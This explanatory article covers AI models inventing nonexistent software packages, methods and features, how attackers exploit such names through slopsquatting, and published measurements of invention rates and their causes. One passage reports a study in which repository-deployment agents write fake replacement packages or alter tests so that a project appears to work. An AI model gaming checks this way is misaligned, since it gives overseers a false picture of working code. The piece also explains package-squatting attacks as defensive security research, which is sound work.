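# How software ecosystems respond to packages, methods and features that AI models invent

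## What happens when an AI model names software that does not exist?

Programmers use large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write code and to look up how software works. Most of the software that the models mention exists, but a model may tell a programmer to install a package that nobody has published or call a method that a library lacks, or it may describe a feature that a product's makers never built. An *invented name* (researchers also write "hallucinated name") is the name of a package, method, feature, repository or web address that a model presents as real but that does not exist when the model names it.

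People act on what AI models invent. Soundslice, a website for learning music, built a feature because ChatGPT's answers had wrongly described it as already available on the site. Maintainers of code libraries sometimes add a method that keeps appearing in AI-generated code. Both researchers and attackers have registered invented package names.

### Packages, registries and the names in between

Most programs depend on code that other people wrote. Developers get this code as *packages*, which are units of reusable code that they install by name with one command. A *registry*, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, is the public service that maps package names to code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, by the independent researcher Churilov (2026), counted about 4.2 million registered names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI in July 2026.

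To install a Python package, a developer types `pip install` and the package's name. Pip looks up the name on PyPI, picks the latest compatible version, and downloads it along with any other packages it needs (its dependencies). JavaScript developers type `npm install`, which works in much the same way. On npm, an organisation can also own a prefix, called a scope, and outsiders cannot register names under it. Outside such scopes, a name generally goes to whoever claims it first.

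Once a package is installed, code loads it by its *import name*, which can differ from the name the developer typed to install it. The standard example, also used in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*, is the image-processing package Pillow. Developers install it as `Pillow` but load it as `PIL`, because it began as an offshoot of an older library with that name. PyPI does not enforce any link between the two names, so anyone who sees an unfamiliar import line and installs a package of the same name may get the wrong package, possibly a malicious one.

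Confusing import names with install names has already distorted measurements of invented packages. Researchers who count invented names mostly report a *mention rate*, the share of all package references in a model's output that are invented. They also look for *universal names*, invented names that every model in a study produces. Churilov had to remove 26 entries from an earlier list of universal names because the models had written correct import lines for real packages that are installed under a different name.

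A model can invent parts of an *API* as well as packages. An API is the set of methods, parameters and addresses through which one program uses another. For example, an image library might offer a method for resizing a picture, with parameters for the new width and height. A model trained on many such libraries can easily write a call to a method that this one does not have.

How much a wrong name matters depends partly on whether a person or a model acts on it. When an assistant only suggests code, a person has to run the install command and might check the name first. An *agent*, a model that runs commands and fetches files itself, may install the package without anyone checking. Many agents also follow *agent skills*, which are files of instructions for doing a task. Developers often share these files and copy them between projects, so a wrong name in a skill spreads with each copy, as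 the invented npm name react-codeshift did.

### One command, run on two different days

Suppose a developer asks a model for help converting some files. The model replies with plausible code and an instruction to run this first:

```
pip install <invented-name>
```

The angle brackets mark a placeholder, and PyPI would not accept them in a real name. On the day of the conversation, nobody has registered the name. The installer requests it from PyPI, receives a "not found" response, and stops with an error, so the developer loses a few minutes.

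Suppose a stranger registers the name the following week. The upload is free, but the stranger needs an account and, according to PyPI's *Common questions*, a verified email address. Although PyPI refuses some names, no one at PyPI or npm reviews a first upload before it goes live, as Churilov points out.

Another developer asks a similar question, gets the same answer from the model and runs the same command. This time the package exists on PyPI, so the installer downloads it and reports success. The stranger's code runs on the developer's computer, sometimes during the installation itself. As pip's *Secure installs* warns, installation by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions", the downloadable forms of packages. If the package arrives as source code, the installer has to build it, which runs code from the package with the developer's own permissions. The Python Developer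 Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* stresses that this happens before the developer has imported anything.

Prebuilt packages skip that step, but their code can still run when a program imports them. The Handbook reports that in a 2026 compromise of the real package lightning, the malicious code started on import.

The npm installer for JavaScript packages used to run scripts included in those packages automatically during installation. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), version 12 by default runs them only if the user explicitly allows it. This gives developers somewhat better protection during installation, but a malicious package can still act once the developer's program loads it.

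Between the two runs of the command, neither the model nor the command changed. Most errors do not behave like this. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, the year stays wrong, and nobody can go back and sign the treaty again. "There is a package with this name" is a claim about a namespace, a set of names that people can take, and where the namespace is open anyone can make the claim true by taking the name. (Strictly speaking, the model was still wrong on the day it answered. But an install command does its work on the day someone runs it, and by then the name may exist.)

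The model in the example implied that the package exists and that it converts files, but registering the name guarantees only that it exists. Whoever owns the name decides what to upload, which might be a good converter, an empty folder or a program that steals passwords. The installer has no record of the model's description, so it cannot compare the package with it.

When an owner deletes a project from PyPI, any other user can register its name, so a recommendation that was sound when the model learned it can later lead to a stranger's code. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, a project already known by a name outside PyPI also has no right to take that name from someone who registered it there.

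### What models invent, and what people do about it

Invented packages are the most exposed case because almost anyone can register the name, while fewer people can add an invented method or feature to existing software.

| What the model invents | What the user runs into | Who can make it real |
|---|---|---|
| A package | The install command fails | Anyone with a registry account, unless the registry blocks the name or an organisation owns its scope |
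| A method or parameter | The program usually stops with an error, though some software silently ignores an unknown parameter | The maintainers of that library or service |
| A product feature | A button, setting or file format that is not there | The company that makes the product |
| A code repository | A "not found" page | Anyone, if the account name in the address is free; otherwise the owner of that account |
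| A web address | An address that leads nowhere, or an error page | Anyone who buys the domain, if it is free; otherwise the domain's owner |

Whether an invention is a security problem or a product question depends largely on who can create the missing item, as shown in the right-hand column. A stranger cannot add a method to someone else's library, so an invented method mostly wastes developers' time and brings maintainers some support requests. But anyone can register a free package name or web domain, including people with no connection to the software the developer wanted.

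The most accommodating response is to build what the model invented. A company can add the feature, and a maintainer can write the missing method or, with less work, add an *alias*, a second name that calls an existing function. Besides helping confused users, this can improve the design. A model's guess reflects its *learned prior*, the general patterns of software it picked up from its training data before it had any details of the particular case. The guess is useful design advice if human programmers would also try the same thing first, but otherwise the maintainer has cluttered the library to accommodate an error.

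For packages, someone may instead make a *defensive registration*, claiming the name with a harmless or empty package so that an attacker cannot. But under PyPI's policy, a package that is empty or has no functionality counts as name squatting, which is grounds for removal. PyPI's administrators can avoid this problem by declaring a name unavailable. They did this with `requirements.txt`, because people who mean to install from a file of that name often leave out part of the command and accidentally request a package called "requirements.txt".

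In *slopsquatting*, an attacker registers a package name that an AI model invented, in order to deliver malicious code to people who install it. Researchers and defenders also reserve such names, and their registrations can look identical to an attacker's from outside, so Churilov does not infer intent from a registration alone.

Developers and their tools can also reject an invented name, most simply by checking that a package exists before installing it. But as Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) explain in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, this check cannot expose an invented name that an attacker has already registered, because the registry then reports a real package. On its own, the check therefore blocks only names that would have failed to install anyway, and lets through the dangerous packages that attackers have registered.

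The remaining option is to correct the model, by training it to stop producing the name or by giving it access to current package lists. The open namespace is a problem here too. If the people training the model use the registry to label names as real or invented, an attacker can get an invented name labeled "real" by registering it.

### Two older attacks and a new word

Attackers were exploiting confusion over package names well before language models wrote code. *Typosquatting* is registering a misspelling of a real package's name to catch typing errors. *Typosquatting in Package Managers* (Nesbitt, 2025) traces it back to at least 2016, when Nikolai Tschacher tested it for a bachelor's thesis. Tschacher uploaded packages with slightly wrong names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems (the registry for the language Ruby). Each package reported back when someone installed it and warned the user about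 the mistake. Over roughly two months, according to the Linux news site LWN, reports came in from more than 17,000 internet addresses: 15,221 for PyPI packages, 1,631 for RubyGems and 525 for npm. LWN reports that 43% of the installs ran with administrator rights, which give a program control of the machine, while Nesbitt puts the share at half.

PyPI now rejects new names that it considers too easy to confuse with existing ones. This helps against misspellings, but less against names that models invent, which often don't resemble any particular existing package.

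*Dependency confusion* can happen even when the person typing makes no mistake. Many companies keep internal packages on a private registry and set up their installers to search it together with the public one. Listing the private registry first gives no protection with pip, which checks every location without priority and takes the best match by version number. So if a company has an internal package at version 1.2.0 and an outsider publishes version 99.0.0 of a package with the same name, the company's computers may fetch the outsider's.

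The security researcher Alex Birsan made this public in February 2021, after using it to run code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. According to a summary by the software developer Willison (2021), Birsan earned over $130,000 in bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws. Criminals could use the method too. In late December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name torchtriton, the same name as a package that the machine-learning project PyTorch hosted on its own index. People who installed PyTorch's nightly Linux build through pip between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package (PyTorch, 2022).

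In each of these attacks, the installer fetches exactly the name it receives, but the package with that name belongs to the attacker. The attacks differ in where the name comes from. A typosquatter relies on typing errors, and Birsan had to hunt for internal names in leaked files and error messages. A slopsquatter takes the name from a model, which may repeat it to many people. Universal names are worse because one registration can reach users of several companies' models. Nesbitt has also suggested that the attacks could merge if a model "invents" a public package whose name a company actually uses internally, but calls the idea speculative and knew of no real case.

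The security researcher Bar Lanyado described the danger of slopsquatting in 2023, but the attack had no name until April 2025. That month Nesbitt, who created the package-tracking service Ecosyste.ms, told Seth Larson, a developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, that it needed a good one. Larson suggested "slopsquatting", which combines "typosquatting" with "AI slop", slang for careless machine-made content, and Nesbitt posted the word on the social network Mastodon. By 8 April Gooding (2025) had explained the term for the security company Socket in *The Rise of Slopsquatting*, crediting both of them. Four days later Willison (2025) quoted Nesbitt's post, which called the attack "the AI brother of typosquatting".

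Larson and Nesbitt had been discussing registries' logs of failed requests, which list the names that people tried to install and could not. A registry could use those logs to find invented names and block them, but an attacker with the same logs would know which names to register. Nesbitt has since heard people describe the logs as "toxic waste".

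## How often do models invent package names?

In April 2026, five widely used models invented between 3.6% and 5% of the package names in their code. Small models that people run on their own computers do much worse, and many invent a fifth of the names or more. These percentages depend on how researchers measure them, including whether they count a module built into Python as a package and which day they look up the name. Such choices have shifted published rates by a fifth or more.

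### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025) was the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, and most later work builds on it. The study tested 16 models from 2023–24: three from OpenAI and 13 open models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of popular packages and had it turn each into a coding request. All 16 models answered in Python and 14 also answered in JavaScript, which produced 576,000 code samples.

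Import lines do not reliably give install names, so the researchers collected the install commands in the answers, then asked the same model which packages the code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the original task. Most of the names therefore come from lists the models wrote in reply, and only a few from the install commands. The researchers counted a name as invented if it was missing from their copy of the PyPI and npm name lists, dated 10 January 2024.

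Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for the open ones, so the often-quoted 19.7% largely reflects which models were tested. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26.12% and 35.71%.

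Bar Lanyado's earlier, smaller tests found much higher rates for two of the same models. The rates were 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues found 5.76% and 4.05% in Python.

An attacker gains little from a name that a model invents only once. To see how often names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and in some of the runs in the remaining 18%.

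Most of the invented names were not near-misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two single-character edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) of a real package's name, and 48.6% were at least six edits away. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages on npm. The models mostly invented different names, and 81% of the names were each produced by only one model.

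### Five newer models

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected one answer per prompt, 199,840 in all. The current results, from version 4 of the paper (November 2026), include both the mention rate and the rate per generation, which is the share of answers that contain at least one invented name.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name | Refusals and empty answers | Package mentions per answer |
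|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 0.49 |

(The last column follows from Churilov's counts: the number of package mentions divided by the number of answers.)

DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five models with downloadable weights, invents package names at a rate similar to the commercial models, so the large gap between the two groups in 2024 has closed among the best models. The best models' rates have barely changed. Churilov compares Haiku's 3.63% with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, but the second figure covers only Python. With JavaScript included, GPT-4 Turbo's rate is about 3.8%.

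The comparison between the two years is rough, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked models to list packages. GPT-4 Turbo's install commands give some idea of how much the method matters. In Python, 3.77% of them named a package that did not exist, close to the model's overall rate. In JavaScript, 8.92% did, more than double the overall rate, though this is based on only 930 commands.

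The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their measured rates of invented names too low.

Every model invented package names more often for Python than for JavaScript (4.38–5.95% of mentions against 1.67–2.93%). In 2024, JavaScript had the higher average rate, at 21.3% against 15.8% for Python. Churilov suggests that the newer models have learned npm's fairly uniform naming better than Python's mixture of styles. The kind of prompt mattered about as much as the language. The five models together invented 2–3% of names on Stack Overflow questions and about 5% on the machine-written requests. Rates measured on popular, well-discussed questions therefore probably understate how often models invent names in more unusual work.

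Of the 2,282 different names that the models invented, 104 came from all five models, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These 104 names are under 5% of the total but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. So although most invented names come from one model or a few, the ones that users see most often tend to come from all five. The registries now hold so many names that 81 of the 104 are within two edits of a registered package, which makes it less surprising that over half are only one edit away.

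Outsiders can register only some of the 104 names. Four are in an npm scope that belongs to the makers of Ember, a web framework, and PyPI blocks some names. In spring 2026, PyPI's security staff and the company Socket reviewed an earlier version of the list and judged that outsiders could register 53 of the names, but Churilov has not repeated that estimate for the current list.

Two older figures from the same project, 127 universal names and mention rates of 4.62–6.10%, still circulate, but version 4 supersedes them. Both appear, for instance, in *幽靈依賴* ("Phantom Dependencies"), a Taiwanese news article by 張 (2026) that came out a month before the correction. The earlier versions checked names against lists published by Spracklen and colleagues, which were out of date by the time of the new runs, and also counted correct import names as inventions.

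For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new checks cut the number of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were names of packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Churilov also could not reproduce the figure of 127 from the stored data, which gave 139 names under the old method. The new checks removed 35 of those, leaving the current 104.

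### What counts as invented

Python's standard library can also distort the count. It is a set of modules, such as `os` and `math`, that every Python installation includes. PyPI does not list these modules, so a naive check counts them as inventions. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on eight small models. Under ordinary settings, the measured rate of invented Python names was 32.3% before correcting for the standard library and 24.7% after. In one of the other set-ups, the gap reached 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for the same error and found no standard-library names among the candidates, so the size of the error depends a good deal on the models and on how researchers ask for the names.

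A model can also suggest a name that exists but belongs to the wrong package. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had listed as inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which models suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The PDF tool is called `tabula-py`, while `tabula` formats plain-text tables, comes from an unrelated author and had its last release in 2012. Churilov's check would correctly count `tabula` as a real package, but a developer who installed it for PDF extraction would get the wrong software.

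The detector in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) flags a name if it is missing from PyPI or if the package's metadata looks suspicious, for example because it has few maintainers or no link to a code repository. It flagged 179 of 823 names, or 21.7%. Spracklen and colleagues reported the same percentage for open models, but the two figures measure different things. Half of the names flagged by the detector existed on PyPI, so about 11% of the 823 names were absent.

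Some ecosystems have no central list to check package names against. Packages for the language Go have web addresses as names, and *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) treats a Go package as invented if its address cannot be reached. By that test, a real package would count as invented if its server were briefly down.

### A truth that changes over time

Anyone can register an unregistered package name, so whether a name looks invented can depend on the date of the registry data used to check it. Suppose a model writes a name in April and a researcher looks it up in November. If the researcher uses a list from the previous year, packages published since then will look invented. If the researcher uses the live registry, a name registered in the summer will look real, although it didn't exist when the model wrote it.

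Both mistakes show up in Churilov's data. Of the names listed as invented in earlier versions, 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the models wrote them. Another 25 names were unregistered in April but had been registered by November. They would have counted as real in a plain lookup that month, though they matter most to someone studying slopsquatting.

Churilov judges each name by whether it existed when the model generated it. Version 4 checks every candidate against the live registries, using two methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counts as absent only if all four checks agree. If a package does exist, it counts as real if it was created before the model's answer, and as an invention that somebody later registered if it was created after. Churilov fixed these definitions in a written plan before starting the live checks and logged every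 later change, though the only evidence for the timing is the project's own records.

Deletions are harder to handle. If an owner removed a PyPI project between April and November, its name would be wrongly counted as the model's invention. This error is probably small, because Spracklen and colleagues found only 133 names in their results that had belonged to packages since deleted from PyPI, or 0.17% of the invented Python names.

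In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) also count a name as invented if it was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends. For example, a model whose training data ends in June 2025 might, in April 2026, name a package first registered in January 2026. Churilov counts that package as real because it existed when the model named it. Krishna and colleagues count it as invented because it could not have been in the training data, so the name must have been a guess.

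Churilov's rule shows whether someone installing the package on the day of the answer would have found it. The rule of Krishna and colleagues is better for testing what a model learned in training, and an attacker cannot make an invented name count as real by registering it before the test. But it would wrongly count a new package as invented if the model had found it on the web.

### From mentions to answers

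A mention rate of 4% can affect a large share of answers. If an answer names ten packages, and each has an independent 4% chance of being invented, the chance that all ten exist is 0.96^10, or about 66%. That leaves about a 34% chance of at least one invention.

Churilov found invented names in only 2.15–3.39% of answers, mainly because few answers name close to ten packages. Every model averaged less than one package per answer, since many coding questions need no outside package. Claude Haiku 4.5 named about 76 packages per hundred answers, and 3.63% of those names were invented, which makes 2.7 invented names per hundred answers. Some answers contained more than one, so 2.34 answers in every hundred had an invented name.

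The 34% figure also assumes that each package name is invented independently of the others, which is doubtful. A request about an obscure tool may produce several invented names at once, while a request about a popular one produces none. If invented names cluster this way, fewer answers contain any, so the true risk for a ten-package answer is probably lower than 34%.

Refusals pull the rate per answer down further. Churilov counts an answer as a refusal if the model declines or returns no usable code. GPT-5.4-mini, which ran with minimal reasoning effort to save money, refused almost a third of the prompts. It has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer. Leaving out the refusals raises its rate per answer from 2.15% to about 3.1%, which puts it in the middle of the group. A comparison of models should therefore include both rates and how often each model gave a usable answer.

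Even the low rates add up for someone who uses a model all day. At Haiku's rate of 2.34%, a developer who asked 30 unrelated questions of this kind would have roughly even odds of getting at least one invented package name.

Krishna and colleagues also counted responses rather than package mentions. They tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust, and found invented packages in 0.22% to 46.15% of responses, depending on the model and language. OpenAI's GPT-4o invented packages in 1.76% of its JavaScript responses, 3.52% of its Python responses and 10.99% of its Rust responses. The study is small. It used 13 tasks, each asked in seven ways and repeated five times, which gives 455 responses for each model and language, so 0.22% is a single response.

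The tasks also range from escaping text for LaTeX to some that few programmers ask for, such as drawing a schematic on a Tektronix 4051, a 1970s desktop computer. For Python, the researchers compared import names directly with the names on PyPI, the practice that had inflated Churilov's earlier figures. The results are better evidence of large differences between models than of how often an ordinary user would encounter an invented package name.

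### Small local models

People run small models on their own machines, often to keep their code private. Djire and colleagues tested eight, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). When asked to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, the models invented between 16.1% and 47.9% of the names. In every family with two sizes, the larger model did better. The lowest rate for any model and language was 7.6%, for Mistral 7B in JavaScript, and the highest was 63.1%, for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in Rust.

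The researchers checked the names against registry lists from March 2026, but the models they tested are older, from families such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The results therefore don't cover the newest small models, though they show that some models people still use fall outside the narrow range that Churilov found among the top models.

The rate also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose one answer lists twelve packages, six of them invented, and another lists a single real one. Counting all mentions together gives a rate of 6 out of 13, or 46%. Weighting each answer equally gives the average of 50% and 0%, or 25%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Djire and colleagues got 47.9% by the first method and 30.0% by the second. The model's longer lists contained a higher proportion of invented packages, which fits the suspicion that inventions cluster together.

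A prompt's wording can affect the rate even more than the model's size. When Raj and Sahu tested Llama 3.1 8B, their detector still flagged a package after one retry in 0–10% of cases for most kinds of everyday task. The share reached 73% for prompts designed to get the model to invent something. Djire and colleagues saw rates rise by up to 45 percentage points when prompts contained made-up package names.

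*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), from Pennsylvania State University, covers a wider range of sizes, with 17 open-weight models from 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. It gave them requests that could not be satisfied, some naming packages that do not exist and others asking for mathematically impossible algorithms. The models produced made-up code for 54% of the requests and correctly refused 31%. Larger models were much better at recognising impossible algorithms and contradictory requirements, but no better at noticing that a package did not exist. This makes sense, since a model can work out that a task is contradictory but has to recall, or look up, whether a package exists.

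### Agents and newer models

An agent that can search the web or query a registry could in principle avoid inventing most package names. Park ran the best-known test, a modest one, for the security company Trend Micro in 2025. *Slopsquatting* compared plain models with coding agents on 100 web-development tasks that required the latest Python libraries. The plain models usually invented nothing, but on some tasks they made up two to four names. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many. Cursor, a code editor that Park had connected to live documentation and web search, invented even fewer, but still made up some.

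Park ran the agents by hand, and only on the ten tasks where the plain models had done worst, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. When researchers repeat only the tasks with the worst results, some errors will disappear by chance, and Spracklen and colleagues had found that 39% of invented names never came back in ten reruns. Several of the ten prompts also told the agent to use libraries that did not exist. An agent that obeyed was failing to object to the user's invention, not making up a name itself.

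Agents can also invent the code for a real package, which a mention rate doesn't count. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes experiments with software projects that need a package the agent can't obtain, for instance because it is on a company's internal server. The right response is to report that the project can't be set up. The agent can make the project's tests pass only by writing a fake replacement for the package or changing the tests.

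Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for frontier models released after March 2026, or for agents doing ordinary work with search enabled. Churilov tested neither agents nor small models. It is also unclear whether today's models repeat invented names as consistently as 2024 models did, because Churilov took only one answer per prompt. The large studies mostly cover Python and JavaScript. Some work on smaller or older models covers Rust, and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) focuses on it, but the five-model comparison does not include it.

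All of these rates cover only packages, not invented methods, parameters or product features, for which there is usually no central list to check against. They also measure what models write, not what people then install. Registries' logs of failed requests could help show what people try to install, although a log entry alone would not show whether the name came from a model, a typing error or a company's internal package.

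## Why do models invent these names and methods and not others?

Most of the names that models invent would be sensible names for real packages or methods. A model learns programmers' naming habits from its training data and can apply them to any request. But those habits don't show whether a package or method with the resulting name exists. The model can learn that only if the package or method appears in its training data, and many real ones appear there only a few times or not at all.

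### How a model puts a name together

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one. Most package names take several tokens, so the model builds them piece by piece, as it builds sentences, without looking anything up. Nesbitt (2025) observes in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* that only some of these predictions match real packages.

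Suppose a developer asks for a Python package that reads an uncommon file format, written here as `<format>`, and nobody has published one. The model has written `pip install` and has to continue. Its training data contained many packages named after a format, such as `pypdf` and `python-docx`, so its probabilities might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| First part | Chance of the first part | Chance that `<format>` follows | Chance of the whole name |
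|---|---|---|---|
| `py` | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |
| `python-` | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| `read-` | 10% | 80% | 8% |

The name `py<format>` never appeared in the model's training data, but it is the most likely output because each of its parts is likely. If the software always picks the most likely token, it produces this name on every run, and if it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it does so in about two runs out of three.

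A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares them and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This changes the chances of the three first parts from 70%, 20% and 10% to about 91%, 7% and 2%, so less randomness makes the invented name more frequent.

Experiments by Spracklen and colleagues support this account. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, the rate of invented names rose only slightly for OpenAI's models. Above 1, where models choose unlikely tokens more often, it rose steeply and reached 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at the maximum setting. The researchers also tried discarding unlikely tokens before each choice. If most inventions came from randomly picking unlikely tokens, this should have removed many of them, but the rate went up by 1.16% on average.

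In the reruns by Spracklen and colleagues, most invented names came back either every time or never. No single probability could produce that split. A name with a two-thirds chance per run would appear in all of ten runs less than 2% of the time, while one with a 99% chance would do so about 90% of the time. Many of the names must therefore have been nearly certain for their prompts, and many others were rare accidents.

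Once a false name is in the text, the model continues from it as it would from a real one. In *Refusing the Impossible*, researchers asked DeepSeek V3.2 to load settings with an npm package that they had made up. The model invented an install command, example code, configuration options, a version for TypeScript and a security tip. When asked about another of the researchers' made-up packages, MiniMax-M3 attributed it to Microsoft.

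### Real parts in new combinations

Go package names are web addresses, so they show clearly how models build names piece by piece. The models tested in *Secure or Suspect?* usually began with a real host, such as github.com, but more than half of the GitHub addresses they wrote did not exist. The host appears in a huge number of training examples, while the rest of the address is specific to one package.

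A model can also merge two real names. The invented npm name react-codeshift, for example, looks like a blend of the tools jscodeshift and react-codemod.

Models often build invented method names from words in the request. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024), Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked models to complete Python code for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. One task contained the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment". The correct method was `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`, but the model turned the comment into `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which matches the library's usual naming style but does not exist. It also passed the invented method three plausible parameters.

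*Hallucination Inspector* (2026) gives an example from Android, where a newer method that takes an `AudioAttributes` object has replaced `setAudioStreamType`. A model updating old code filled in the object with `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, a constant that does not exist. The name combines `CONTENT_TYPE_`, a prefix used by real constants for that object, with "stream" from the old method's name. The paper distinguishes made-up constants and classes from made-up methods, and from real methods called on the wrong kind of object. A program can find all of these errors by checking the documentation, but for a method it first has to work out what kind of object the code is using.

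Models are also bad at rejecting well-formed names that somebody else made up. In *Refusing the Impossible*, they caught misspelled package names 86% of the time but wrote code for correctly spelled fictional ones 94% of the time. Presenting the same task as routine work instead of a question raised the rate of made-up answers by 21 percentage points. Larger models did somewhat better with plausible non-existent packages and features: the rate fell from 88% for the smallest models to 61% for the largest. But for npm and Rust packages, even the largest models failed on 85% of the prompts.

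### Conventions that do not carry over

A model may use a name or a habit that is correct in another language. The invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues collected matched real JavaScript packages on npm about ten times as often as they matched packages in eight other registries combined. This may overstate how much models confuse the two languages, because npm has millions of names and a plausible Python name will sometimes match one by coincidence.

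*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* gives a more detailed breakdown for Rust, whose packages are called crates. The models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, seemed to invent 22% of the crates in their code. The paper attributes 45% of these inventions to models treating part of Rust's standard library as a separate crate, possibly a habit from Python, where standard library modules and separate packages are imported the same way.

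These figures are doubtful, however, because the researchers' parser treated the word before a double colon as a possible crate, and in Rust that word can also be a data type. For example, `HashMap::new()` is correct code if the file has already imported `HashMap`. The paper describes such cases as missing that import, but the parser, as described, would pick up the type's name either way. Several of the ten most frequent "inventions" are standard types, and five more are a type's name with a stray "t" in front, which looks like the remains of a tab character (written `\t` in code). Much of the 22% may therefore be correct code.

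The same problem affects the paper's finding that models leave out hyphens where real crate names have them. The examples given for this finding are real Rust type names in lower case. The paper also reports that 38.9% of the most repeated other names occur in another language or system, such as Python or Windows, but these names came from the same parser.

Within a single language, models usually go wrong by confusing import names with install names. Every file that uses a package contains its import name, while install commands appear mainly in documentation and tutorials, so the import name is probably far more common in a model's training data. A model that puts the import name in an install command may be naming a package that does not exist. Churilov suggests that tutorials add to the confusion by referring to packages by their import names or informal names.

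The same problem occurs in JavaScript with the web framework Ember. Ember programs load modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which look like npm packages in an organisation's scope, but Ember ships them only inside its main package. Churilov attributes the Ember names on the list of universal names to models extending a convention too far. However, some of these mentions may be correct import lines, because Churilov corrects for import names only in Python. That correction uses a list of about 1,157 common import names, so rarer ones still count as inventions.

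### Methods that used to exist

Models' outdated knowledge explains few invented packages, since hardly any of the invented names that Spracklen and colleagues found had belonged to deleted packages. Outdated knowledge matters much more for methods, because libraries often rename or remove them while years of old code stay online.

A method is *deprecated* when its makers advise against using it and may later remove it. It still works until it is removed, so a model that suggests it before then is giving outdated advice but hasn't invented anything. After the removal, the same suggestion refers to a method that no longer exists. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, cite earlier work in which models used deprecated calls 25–38% of the time across eight Python libraries.

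Their own experiment tested whether models would stop writing code the old way when told about a change. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries such as NumPy and SciPy, released after December 2023, and asked 11 models with older training data to write code that used the new version. With only a short description of the change, about 25% of the answers didn't use it, and just 43% of the rest ran. With the full documentation, 7% didn't use it, and 66% of the rest ran. Overall, about a third of all answers used the change and ran with the description alone, compared with about 60% with the documentation.

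When models had the documentation, they had the most trouble with methods that kept their name but changed their parameters. The old parameters still look right after the familiar name, so the model tends to use them despite the documentation. Having the models check and correct their own code raised the share that ran by another nine percentage points. Among the answers that still failed to run, 27% had wrong parameters and 16% assumed behaviour that the method did not have.

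The models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, were old by 2026, so newer ones may do better. But every model's training data ends at some point, and libraries keep changing after that.

### Mistakes that people had already published

A model can also copy an error from its training data. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) lists low-quality training code among the causes of invented code. When ChatGPT described a phone-lookup service that the mapping company OpenCage had never offered, the company blamed mistaken tutorials.

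The number of invented package names that have such a source is unknown. The companies behind the leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for the names. Spracklen and colleagues left the precise causes of invented packages an open question, and Churilov suggested tutorials as an explanation but did not measure their role.

### Facts that appear only once

Some errors would remain even if every page in the training data were correct. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows why for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nothing else about a person reveals the date, so a model that hasn't learned it has to guess. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

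The argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Removing one randomly chosen birthday mention from the training data erases the fact if that birthday was mentioned only once. The share of facts that appear only once therefore indicates how often a new question will concern a fact that the training data never mention.

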